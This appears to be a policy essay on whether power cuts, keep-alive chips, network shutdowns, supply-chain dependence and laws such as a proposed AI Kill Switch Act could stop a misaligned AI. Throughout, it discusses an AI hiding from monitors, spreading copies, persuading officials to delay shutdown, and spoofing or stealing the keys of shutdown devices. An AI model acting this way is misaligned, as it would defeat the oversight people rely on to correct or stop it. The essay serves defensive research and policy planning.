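Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, responds that such guarantees don't last. One can check a fixed, finite system in principle, though in the worst case not in any reasonable time. But once the system can rewrite itself, no general procedure can tell whether a property certified today will survive the next change. If a more capable AI does the checking, someone has to certify that AI too. This limits certificates for AIs that modify themselves, but the limit applies to a checker that is never wrong, always reaches a verdict and does so in reasonable time. A cautious checker gives up only the second requirement, by rejecting everything it can't prove safe. It would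 reject many harmless systems, and it would have to start again after every modification.

The proofs matter mainly for the first step of oversight, noticing that a system is dangerous. Cutting the power stops a program whether or not anyone could have predicted what it would do. Even for that first step, the proofs rule out only perfection, and a lever can have a high floor without being perfect. The proofs also don't depend on a capability gap. The harmful program in Alfonseca and colleagues' proof is two lines long and has no intelligence of its own, so the result applies equally to simple software and to a superintelligence, and the limit it sets gets no worse as AI improves. The reach premise, by contrast, requires levers to fail because the AI is far ahead.

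## Physical levers: power, chips and networks

The exposure premise is that every lever has a step the AI can attack. Cutting the power, locking the chips and disconnecting the network are the hardest cases for it because they act directly on machines. The argument from superiority fails if even one of them has no such step. If they all have one, levers that rely more on human judgement will probably do no better.

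### The case for the plug

Chips compute by switching transistors on and off, which takes energy. Without electricity the switching stops, and so does any planning the program was doing. An AI can prepare for a power cut in advance, but it can't think of a response afterwards, because it is no longer running. This is as true of a superintelligence as of a pocket calculator, so the effect step has a flat survival curve, with a chance of success close to 100% at any capability gap.

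Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, look for safeguards based on similar limits in the complexity of computation, in information theory and in the difficulty of manipulating the physical world. In their main example, two people exchange a secret message while an AI named AIvan tries to read it. As AIvan grows stronger, and eventually invents new physics, the defenders add protections, ending with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message that they keep secret and use only once. Every message of that length is then equally compatible with the encrypted text, so greater intelligence doesn't help AIvan identify the real one. Vermeer and Heitzenrater call the existence of reliable safeguards a hypothesis and don't expect perfect protection.

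A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, objects that people of ordinary intelligence have already got past many of the safeguards RAND recommends, sometimes by manipulating other people. This can be true even though a one-time pad is mathematically unbreakable and an AI can't run without electricity. Each of these limits protects only one step, and an AI would attack the others. It doesn't have to break the pad if someone hands over the key, or run without electricity if the operator never cuts the power.

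### What a larger gap does to the other four steps

A larger capability gap most directly weakens people's ability to notice a dangerous AI, because the AI can get better at hiding. To notice it, people have to know where the machines are and recognise that one of them is running something dangerous.

Large data centres are hard to conceal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests checking that a data centre is off by measuring its power draw, accounting for any on-site generators and possibly using thermal imaging. Even a vastly more capable AI can't run thousands of busy chips without power. But power draw doesn't reveal whether a model is obedient or misaligned. As the capability gap grows, overseers may therefore remain good at finding big data centres but may lose all ability to recognise bad behaviour inside them.

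An AI that has left the big data centres is harder to find. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a paper from MIRI, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rate the tracking of chip shipments and the inspection of data centres as technologically ready, but say there are no working prototypes of chips that can report their own location. They say that tracking down an AI that has spread widely could be "very difficult or effectively impossible".

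Existing monitors miss many attacks even without a superhuman opponent. Scribner reports that Anthropic ran its AI monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor missed 20 of them in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. Since it always caught eight of the 40, its average detection rate was at least 20%. If each run had given it an independent 20% chance of catching each attack, only about four attacks would have escaped all ten runs, rather than 20, so repetition helped much less than one might expect.

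The gap weakens the decision step mainly through persuasion. Vermeer and Heitzenrater recommend controls that require several people to act together, because persuasion is uncertain and a failed attempt may expose the AI. Whether this helps depends on what the people must agree to. Suppose an AI has an independent 30% chance of persuading each of three officials. If all three must consent before it gets more access, it succeeds 2.7% of the time. If all three must consent to a shutdown, it needs to persuade only one of them to refuse, so it blocks the shutdown 66% of the time. If any one of them can order a shutdown, the AI must persuade all three, so its chance of blocking one falls to 2.7%, but there are more false alarms.

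Officials may also hesitate for reasons unrelated to the AI's ability. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it unclear who would use the proposed American kill switches, and when. Another reason is collateral damage, which physical design can reduce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises against putting important non-AI computing in the same building as AI chips, since a power cut would stop both. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that authorities should take a drastic measure only once the incident threatens about as much damage as the measure would cause. By that rule, food reserves and backup supplies make a shutdown easier to justify by reducing the damage it would do.

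The capability gap affects whether people can carry out a shutdown order only to the extent that software is involved. A technician who opens a circuit breaker by hand does not depend on the computers. If the order goes through a building's control system or the grid operator's network, a capable AI has something to attack. Gruetzemacher therefore proposes that every large power source keep a physical shutdown that people control and that cannot be bypassed by cyber means alone. This is fairly ordinary engineering, though Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it. Manual control is also less of an advantage if the AI controls robots on the site.

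The final step, making the effect last, gets harder as AI gets better at spreading and at planning its own return. Gruetzemacher distinguishes between containing an AI and neutralising it. A blackout contains the AI but leaves its files on the disks, so restoring power can bring back the original danger. He suggests restarting machines in a restricted mode for diagnosis, and requiring two people to authenticate physically before a power system restarts. People could also leave the hardware off for good or replace it, which would make them almost certain that the AI was gone. He doubts they would accept the cost unless the damage had already come close to threatening human survival.

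How well physical levers work depends heavily on how early people use them. Gruetzemacher describes a narrow window in which a capable AI has escaped but still relies on computers that people can identify. A wider capability gap would presumably shorten this window, since a better planner needs less time to find alternatives. But spreading to other devices may also make the AI less capable. He notes that running an AI across many consumer devices could take excessive computation and involve long delays. If people drove the AI out of data centres, it might survive only in a slower form, which would narrow the gap.

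### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much the weakest step matters. Suppose people have a 0.9 chance of noticing the problem, then a 0.9 chance of deciding to cut the power and a 0.99 chance of carrying out the order. The effect is certain, and the chance that it lasts is 0.8. The lever then works with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 1.0 × 0.8 ≈ 0.64

or 64% of the time. Now let the AI become much better at hiding, so that the chance of noticing falls to 0.1 and nothing else changes:

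0.1 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 1.0 × 0.8 ≈ 0.07

The lever now works 7% of the time, although the power cut is as certain as before. The table adds two cases in which the AI has learned to keep copies elsewhere. All the inputs are invented.

| Case | Noticing | Deciding | Carrying out | Effect | Lasting | Lever works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate gap | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 64% |
| AI hides well | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 7% |
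| AI has copies elsewhere | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 8% |
| AI hides well and has copies elsewhere | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9% |

If the AI hides well, perfecting every other step would raise the overall chance of success only from 7% to 10%. Raising the chance of detection from 10% to 30% would triple it to 21%. Better switches therefore help little when detection is the weak step.

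The example is optimistic in one respect, because it changes each step separately. In reality, if people notice late, the AI has had more time to spread and make itself useful, which also lowers the chances that they decide to act and that the effect lasts. The bottom row may be the usual result when an AI hides successfully.

### Three global options against an AI that has spread

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, November 2025) examines three measures for use if the last step has failed and copies of the AI are running worldwide: an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and the release of specialised AI tools. Vermeer chose measures that could have global reach and that the United States could conceivably carry out alone and at short notice. The paper deliberately leaves out cutting power to data centres and trying to deter or persuade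 the AI. It also makes the demanding assumptions that the AI threatens catastrophe, is or will soon be globally distributed, and can function without human maintainers.

Nuclear warheads exploding in space would produce the electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce more than three-quarters of the maximum field strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. Buildings also weaken the field, tenfold if they have metal siding and no windows, and large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. Nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

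The pulse's collateral harm could easily outweigh its benefit. Vermeer expects massive damage to the electricity grid, which people would need in order to keep fighting the AI. If the AI had shielded robots or good backups, the attack might leave it better off relative to humanity. The attack would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. He concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option.

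Shutting down the internet would aim to stop the AI from spreading further and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers three ways of doing it:

- Network providers could withdraw the routes by which networks find each other. This would require control of nearly all the largest providers, most of which are probably outside the United States.
- The operators of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, could shut down its central servers. Nine of the 12 operators have their headquarters in the United States and the rest are in allied countries. But the names exist for the convenience of people, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
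- Workers could disconnect the exchange points and undersea cables that carry the traffic. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most of it. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned cables, however, and Vermeer thinks it physically impossible to disconnect everything in time.

None of these would remove the AI. People would have to do that separately, without the internet to coordinate the work. Financial systems, public safety services and the control of critical infrastructure would suffer in the meantime.

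The specialised AI tools are "digital vermin", which would multiply and use up the computing resources the rogue AI needs, and a "hunter/killer" AI, which would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. Vermeer considers such tools relatively more likely to work, but highly speculative. A tightly restricted hunter might lose to an unrestricted opponent, but removing the restrictions might create a second rogue AI. The hunter's main advantage is that people could give it entire data centres, whereas the rogue AI would have to scavenge for computing power. Gruetzemacher would use these tools to clean up after containment, because they don't immediately cut off what the AI depends on. Of the three options, only these tools could improve as AI improves, which matters if the gap keeps growing.

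Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools, even combined, are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread globally. He wants governments to plan and coordinate before a crisis, and above all to prevent one.

His pessimism about global measures is consistent with his remark to Hall that a local cutoff is easy. The paper says that if authorities could identify specific targets, they would do better to cut the power to a region or a group of data centres. MIRI is among the strongest defenders of the argument from superiority, yet Barnett and colleagues there describe shutting down an AI confined to data centres as technically fairly straightforward. They say it is unclear whether anyone could shut down one that had spread across personal computers. People on both sides largely agree about the physical facts, but disagree about whether a misaligned AI would still be in one place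 when people acted.

Many of the obstacles Vermeer describes, such as foreign network providers, redundant cables and thick walls, would hinder a shutdown however intelligent the AI was. Gruetzemacher similarly imagines a swarm of modestly capable agents that are hard to eradicate because they are everywhere and copy themselves. The difficulty of global shutdown is therefore good evidence that an AI's spread weakens physical levers, but weaker evidence that its superior intelligence does. Intelligence matters most in helping the AI spread in the first place and find new routes when people close the old ones.

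### Chips that stop by default

Emergency shutdown systems usually need a trigger. Feldgoise and colleagues explain that a refinery's safety system, for example, halts the process when it detects hazardous conditions. Keep-alive chips such as Nitzberg's don't need a trigger to shut down.

The idea became prominent through export controls. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommended a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. Where rules required a licence, the module would block the chip unless the maker or a regulator kept renewing the licence. One aim was to make smuggled chips useless. Many chips already had some of the necessary features, which iPhones use to prevent the installation of unauthorised applications. But the existing versions could not reliably withstand a well-funded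 attacker with physical access, and CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure ones. In mid-2025 Barnett and colleagues still rated the technological readiness of hardware mechanisms for controlling how people use chips as low.

Licences can also run out with use instead of time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence for a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows down until the operator gets another. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, combines this kind of meter with a much more robust lock. He would build thousands of small circuits called security blocks into each chip, and give each block control of some operation the chip can't do without, such as addition or the routing of data. Every block works as follows:

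1. It generates a new random number and sends it to the authoriser.
2. The authoriser signs the number with a secret key and returns the result as a licence.
3. The block checks the signature and, if it is genuine, increases its usage allowance.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and when none is left the block stops working.

An old licence is useless because each licence applies to only one number. Restarting the chip doesn't help either, because the allowance starts at zero. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of the area of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

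Having so many blocks reverses attackers' usual advantage in computer security. They normally need to find only one weakness, but here they would have to get past every block without damaging the chip. If they had, say, a 99% chance of defeating each of 1,000 blocks, and the attempts were independent, their chance of defeating them all would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. But if all the blocks shared a design flaw, an attacker who found it could defeat them all. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs, including some that use different cryptography and some that use none. He assesses the lock against secret billion-dollar projects and, more ambitiously, against governments, but nobody knows how well it would resist an AI far more capable than either.

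Keep-alive chips remove some steps of the lever and leave others:

- **Noticing.** The authorities no longer have to find a chip in order to stop it. Petrie chose this design because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to hidden chips without an internet connection. But they still have to recognise that the system is dangerous.
- **Deciding.** A deadlock now stops the chip, provided that each renewal requires a real decision. If renewal is automatic, stopping it takes a decision again, and everything that makes people reluctant to use an ordinary switch returns.
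- **Carrying out.** No technician has to visit the building. The people who hold the signing keys become the new target, since a thief with the keys could issue unlimited licences. Petrie would require several independent parties to cooperate in using them.
- **The effect.** This step becomes less certain than with a cable, because it depends on the lock working.
- **Lasting.** A chip without a licence stays off, even if someone restores the power. The lock does nothing about older chips or consumer devices that lack it.

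How long a licence lasts also matters. Nitzberg's one-minute signal would stop a system quickly, but a short communications failure could stop every data centre that relied on it. Petrie recommends licences lasting days, with satellite links or physical delivery as backups, but the AI could then keep running for days after the authorities refused to renew its licence. As more essential services came to depend on AI, pressure for longer licences would probably grow.

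A licence with a fixed end date that nobody can extend would remove the need for anyone to notice a problem. In the worked example, it would raise the chance of success from 7% to about 79% when the AI hides well, because success would then depend only on the order being carried out (0.99) and the effect lasting (0.8). But it would also shut down every useful and well-behaved system on that date. If officials may renew the licence whenever they see no problem, success again depends on noticing one. Frequent renewals wouldn't necessarily help, because an AI that can pass one inspection may pass a hundred similar ones, as the Anthropic test suggests. The nightly timer mentioned earlier has a different weakness, since it lets the AI resume every morning.

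An alarm can also make pausing the default. According to Scribner, OpenAI's responders now have to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This makes indecision less likely to keep a dangerous system running. Lacsina, in *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*, describes Nvidia's Sentry, which can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of its crossing a security boundary. That is much faster than any human decision, but an AI that does harm without crossing a boundary would not trigger Sentry.

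Gruetzemacher adds the useful rule that any such device, if compromised, should disconnect the system. An AI would then gain nothing by merely breaking the device. It would have to make the device falsely signal that all was well, which is presumably harder, but a far more capable AI might succeed.

### Dependence on people and supply chains

Even an AI that evaded every off switch would need somebody to keep its hardware running. Gruetzemacher lists five things an AI operating worldwide would depend on: data centres, networks, robots, production and power. Human workers and firms currently play a large part in providing all five. Technicians replace broken parts, power stations need fuel and maintenance, and chip factories need materials from many suppliers. People could in principle stop an AI by refusing to do this work.

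A lever works for people only if every step in using it succeeds, but an AI operating worldwide has a similar weakness, because it fails if it loses any one of the five. People therefore don't have to control the whole economy, only something essential that the AI can't replace. Chip production is the most promising candidate. Barnett and colleagues note that it takes place in a few dozen advanced factories, which are expensive, large and fragile. According to CNAS, a few allied countries account for the supply chain of the most advanced chips, with important parts in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan.

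But withholding chips takes a long time to work. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of an AI's remaining chips failed each year and it could get no replacements. It would still have 59% of its original chips after five years and 35% after ten. An AI with spares, or one that needed only a small part of its hardware, could last longer. Halting chip production is much better at limiting how capable future systems become, and therefore how large the gap grows, than at stopping a system that is already dangerous. Cutting off electricity works much faster, but the AI may not need the whole grid. Gruetzemacher allows that some of the five dependencies could be enough for an AI to survive locally, so a single site with its own power supply might outlast a blackout.

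Withdrawing human labour requires the same first three steps as using any other lever. Workers have to know that they are serving a misaligned AI, agree to stop and then stop. If the AI pays its bills through ordinary companies, they may never have reason to suspect it. Even if some of them refused to work, it could hire others. Dependence on people gives an AI a reason to keep them alive and working, but not a reason to obey them. It might behave well until it no longer needed them.

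Automation would remove this lever, though probably not at a steady rate. As long as one essential job requires people, they can still stop the AI by refusing to do it. If machines took over 19 of 20 such jobs, the people doing the last one would hold the veto. A small group can organise a strike more easily than a whole economy can, but it is also easier to bribe, deceive or threaten. The veto would disappear when machines took over the last job, so observers who tracked only the share of work done by people might see a gradual decline and not anticipate the sudden loss.

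People may be coming to depend more on AI. Gruetzemacher describes a "slow capture" over several years, in which critical sectors rely increasingly on AI and people lose the skills to manage without it. Refusing to work would therefore hurt people more and the AI less each year. Vermeer's paper starts at the end of this process, with an AI that needs no human maintainers, which is one reason so few of his options look promising.

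Gruetzemacher proposes fitting autonomous robots with a hardware lock that software can't override, which would stop them working unless infrastructure under human control periodically authorised them. This would give people back some of the power that human workers used to have. It would work as long as every robot the AI could use had a lock, which would be hard to ensure once robots were building other robots.

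## Institutional levers: law, divided authority and the people who decide

Physical levers fail mostly because people notice too late, hesitate or switch the power back on. Institutional levers depend almost entirely on people, because they take effect through people following a rule, an order or an incentive. A court can order a company to withdraw a model, a regulator can suspend a licence, a board can dismiss an executive who won't comply, and an insurer can refuse cover. A court order doesn't stop the chips directly, as a power cut does, so it has no effect if everyone ignores it.

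The exposure premise is easy to accept for institutions, because every step depends on people whom an AI might influence. It is less obvious how often the AI would succeed. Institutions have always had to restrain people cleverer than their overseers, and they often manage it.

### Why rules can hold against a cleverer party

If one employee approves a company's payments and another records them, even a brilliant thief needs an accomplice. Dividing authority this way works best when the people differ from each other, because an argument that persuades an engineer may not persuade an auditor who has another employer and would lose her licence by agreeing. But as the example of the three officials showed, dividing authority helps the AI if everyone must agree before a shutdown.

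Slow procedures give people more time to find out that something is wrong. Suppose an AI has to keep up a deception while an application goes through, and each week brings a 2% chance that somebody sees through it. The chance that the deception lasts a year is

0.98⁵² ≈ 0.35

so a year's delay exposes it about two times in three. If a more capable AI cuts the weekly risk to 0.1%, the same delay exposes it only 5% of the time. Delay multiplies whatever ability people have to detect a deception, and it is useless if they have none.

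Liability gives people a reason to refuse even when they can't rebut the argument for agreeing. A compliance officer who is personally liable for waiving a rule can still say no, and compliance officers routinely do. Liability also brings in insurers and investors who never deal with the AI. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it much less from risking a catastrophe than from risking an ordinary accident.

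Institutions have a mixed record against clever people. Bernard Madoff ran an investment fraud in New York for many years. In 2009 the inspector general of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, found that the agency had received six substantive complaints about him since 1992 without uncovering the scheme. Madoff's stories satisfied examiners, but he still had to pay his clients, and the scheme collapsed in December 2008 because they asked for billions of dollars that he didn't have. A deceiver can more easily talk his way past a check that depends on somebody's opinion than one that depends on a hard fact, such as whether money was paid out or a machine was switched off.

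### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case for relying on ordinary institutions is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. A system can be extremely capable and still have little power if the people who deploy it limit what it can access.

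Narayanan and Kapoor think people have many ways to keep those limits in place besides aligning the AI or having a person check every output. Their examples include audits, monitoring, automatic circuit breakers and the security principle of giving a program only the access its task requires. They expect supervising AI to become a large part of human work. They also think companies have commercial reasons to keep control, and point to self-driving cars, where Waymo grew while competitors with worse safety records, such as Uber and Cruise, dropped out.

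All this is plausible for a system that is merely unreliable. It is weaker support for using institutional levers against a misaligned AI, because Narayanan and Kapoor do not work through a case where the AI studies the audit in order to pass it. They regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk and would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure than design policy around that one. They mostly argue about whether an AI would ever gain enough power for such a case to matter. In the terms used here, they dispute attainability and timing more than reach.

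They have since clarified the limits of their claim. In a joint article from late 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they and Kokotajlo and others who wrote the AI 2027 scenario agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI", a general system far more capable than any at the time. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it came soon. So even the leading advocates of ordinary institutions do not claim that those institutions would work against every possible AI.

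### What the economics of principals and agents leaves out

Economists have long studied how a principal, who wants a job done, can control an agent, who does the job and knows more than the principal does. In 2019 the economist Robin Hanson used this research to question the fear that people would gradually lose control to the AIs working for them. He argued that better-informed agents earn more than they otherwise would, but that the economists' models don't predict they will take everything.

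A textbook model makes his point clearer. An agent can work, at a cost *c* to itself, or idle. The project succeeds with probability *p* if the agent works and *q* if it idles. The principal sees only whether the project succeeded, and pays a bonus *b* if it did. Working is worthwhile for the agent when *pb* − *c* is at least *qb*, so the smallest bonus that gets the work done is

*b* = *c* / (*p* − *q*)

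The agent's expected gain above the cost of its effort, which economists call its agency rent, is then *qc* / (*p* − *q*). With *p* = 0.8, *q* = 0.4 and *c* = 10, the bonus is 25 and the rent is 10. Intelligence doesn't appear in the formula, so two agents with the same costs and probabilities would earn the same rent even if one were far more intelligent.

But a more intelligent agent may be better at making idleness look like success, which would push *q* up towards *p*. At *q* = 0.79, the bonus has to be 1,000 and the rent is 790. When the two probabilities are equal, no bonus works, because the principal can no longer infer anything from the outcome about what the agent did. Hanson's reassurance therefore depends on the principal still being able to tell good work from bad, and a large capability gap threatens that ability.

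In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson found that economists had rarely modelled agents much more capable than their principals, and that the models usually assume somebody will enforce the contract. They also thought agency rents too narrow a measure of what could go wrong, since an agent can harm its principal without gaining much. They concluded that the principal-agent literature doesn't conflict with the worry about AI but gives little information about it. Economists have thoroughly modelled agents who know more than their principals, and knowing more is arguably a large part of being cleverer. But in those models the principal generally knows what the agent could do, even when it can't see what the agent is doing, and the theory doesn't cover an agent that can also choose who enforces the contract.

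### How persuasiveness grows with model size

The opposing case is that every institutional lever depends on human decisions, and that a capable enough AI could persuade, deceive or become indispensable to the people making them. Of these, researchers have measured persuasion most directly. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 24 language models write 720 messages on ten American political issues, then tested the messages on 25,982 people. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Most of that advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for whether a message was coherent and on topic, and the best models already scored close to the maximum on that measure.

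Conversation gives an AI more ways to persuade, since it can answer objections. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models talk with 76,977 people in Britain about 707 political issues. A tenfold increase in the computation behind a model added about 1.6 points to its effect on a 100-point scale of agreement. Specialized training and instructions mattered more. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructing it to use a better strategy, such as packing in information, by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

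Each tenfold increase in computing power adds roughly 1.6 points, so a thousandfold increase would add less than five. The curve therefore flattens sharply when plotted against computing power, but it is roughly straight when plotted against the number of tenfold increases, with no sign of a ceiling. The curve also tracks only model size, whereas the capability gap concerns ability, and the gains from training show that a model can become more persuasive without growing. The models in both experiments date from early 2025 or before, so the results can't show whether the curve bends up or down at the level of the strongest models of late 2026.

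Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. They object that in many persuasion tests, participants lose nothing by changing their answer to a survey question. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues addressed part of this objection in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). They paid people for correct answers on a quiz while a persuader tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding. Participants followed the model about 68% of the time and the human persuaders about 60%. The model was better at both honest and deceptive persuasion, and its deceptions cost participants money. But the sums were small, and the participants had no particular reason to distrust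 their adviser.

Nobody in these experiments held an office, had colleagues to consult or knew that a mistake might cause a catastrophe. An official deciding on a shutdown would have all three advantages, and could refuse to speak to the AI at all. But the experiments lasted minutes, whereas an AI inside an organisation could have months with the same people, and it may not need to change anybody's mind. An official who is already reluctant to shut down a valuable service needs only a reason to wait another day. Providing that reason takes much less persuasion than turning a determined opponent into a supporter, and this kind of persuasion is the most likely to affect whether an institutional lever is used.

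### Not knowing who is responsible

An AI could also leave officials willing to act but unsure against whom. RAND simulated such a crisis in 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which 50 participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council. Seventeen were current or former government officials or their staff, and the rest were analysts. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

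The players' response depended on who they thought was responsible. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought they would need China's rapid cooperation to lock down networks. They saw these responses as mutually exclusive, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help.

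A misaligned AI in this position would only need to keep people unsure who had attacked, without convincing them that it was harmless. Governments that already suspect each other would create much of that doubt themselves. The players found some measures that made sense whoever was to blame, including isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. A government that prepares such measures in advance can act before it has decided who is to blame.

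In every run, players also doubted whether the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of the affected systems. They didn't know which systems were most at risk or what to unplug first, so they relied on the government's standing list of critical sectors. Many said an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as the scenario assumed, but that judgement follows largely from how RAND wrote the scenario. The confusion over blame is better evidence, because it arose in all four groups and didn't depend on a superhuman opponent. No AI played against the officials, and after a week RAND told them where the blame lay, which a real adversary might have kept hidden.

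### Whether people would use a switch that works

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, which had full legal authority to do so, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days almost all of the company's staff had threatened to leave, and in less than a week Altman was back in his post. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* treats this as a rehearsal for a shutdown, in which the board was able to act but the people around it forced it to reverse its decision. Senior employees stood to receive millions of dollars each from a share sale that valued the company at a reported 86 billion dollars, and the dismissal put that sale at risk. The essay predicts the same pattern with a misbehaving AI, because shutting it down would hurt many identifiable people, while the benefit would be a smaller chance of some unknown disaster for everybody.

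A commenter under the essay drew the opposite lesson. He thought many people supported the board at first and turned against it only when it gave no good reason for its actions. He believed switching off an AI would work if there were a reason to do it. This is a fair reading of 2023, and it suggests some hope for cases with clear evidence. There is less hope if a misaligned AI is good at hiding, because the people in charge would have to justify a decision with very serious downsides using ambiguous evidence, much as the board did.

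People sometimes stop profitable products. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China's aviation regulator grounded the aircraft within a day. Other regulators followed, including the American one three days after the crash. Divided authority helped, because one regulator could act without waiting for the rest and its decision put pressure on them. But the grounding came only after the second crash, and the two crashes killed 346 people. Institutions that learn this way need a disaster they can survive, and according to the argument from superiority, a misaligned AI would not give them one.

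The costs themselves push a company towards waiting longer than the public would want. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shutdown costs one billion dollars and that ignoring a real alarm leads to a trillion dollars of damage. For society, stopping is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds

1 billion / 1 trillion = 0.1%

Now suppose that the company bears the whole cost of the shutdown but can lose at most its own value, 50 billion dollars. Stopping is then in its interest only if the chance exceeds 2%, twenty times the earlier threshold. If an alarm has a 1% chance of being real, a shutdown is therefore in the public's interest but not in the company's. Giving the decision to an official removes this conflict. But even an official who always makes the right choice will shut down a valuable service unnecessarily in 99 out of 100 such cases, and each false alarm makes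 the next shutdown harder to defend.

The usual proposals try to settle the shutdown decision before a crisis. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system". Second Thoughts would give shutdown authority to an independent body with clear criteria and regular rehearsals, on the model of the range safety officer who can destroy a rocket that veers off course. Range safety works partly because the criteria are measurable, the launch company can't overrule the officer, and a rocket can't behave well while the officer is watching and veer off later. The essay says that unambiguous criteria for an AI would be difficult to write, and that relying on a shutdown is "an extremely questionable safety plan" even with every precaution.

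People may also fail to keep a system off. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016, sixteen hours after releasing it, because users had taught it to post offensive material. About a week later, as Second Thoughts recounts, the company accidentally put it back online during testing, even though Tay had done nothing to bring this about.

### The law in December 2026

Congress has not yet given the US government a kill switch for AI. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, and it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting other officials. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports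 that the department could intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend. Before using the power, someone would therefore have to establish what the developer intended, or at least make a guess they could defend.

According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers a system only if training it took more than $100 million of computing and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The revenue test would exclude a dangerous model that is new or that a company keeps for its own use. It also selects the services that are most expensive to stop. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, which is ample for most industrial accidents but a long time when an AI is spreading.

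The bill also appears not to cover the incident that prompted it. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a security test. The bill excludes incidents that occur in structured testing, and it applies to systems offered to third parties. Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. At any given time, some of the world's most capable systems are unreleased and still being tested.

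A company that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to 20 million dollars a day, or 7.3 billion dollars a year. A service with annual revenue above that would bring in more than the company paid in fines, so the fines alone would not make it cheaper for the largest services to comply. However, a court could do more than fine a company, and few executives would openly defy an order during an emergency.

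Lieu wants the bill passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. If it isn't, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, though Lieu will by then be part of the leadership of a Democratic House. As introduced, another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting. A later outline from one of its sponsors would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal rules. Fifty states with their own powers are a nuisance for companies, but they make the country's levers more independent, because one mistaken or captured federal agency could not disable all of them.

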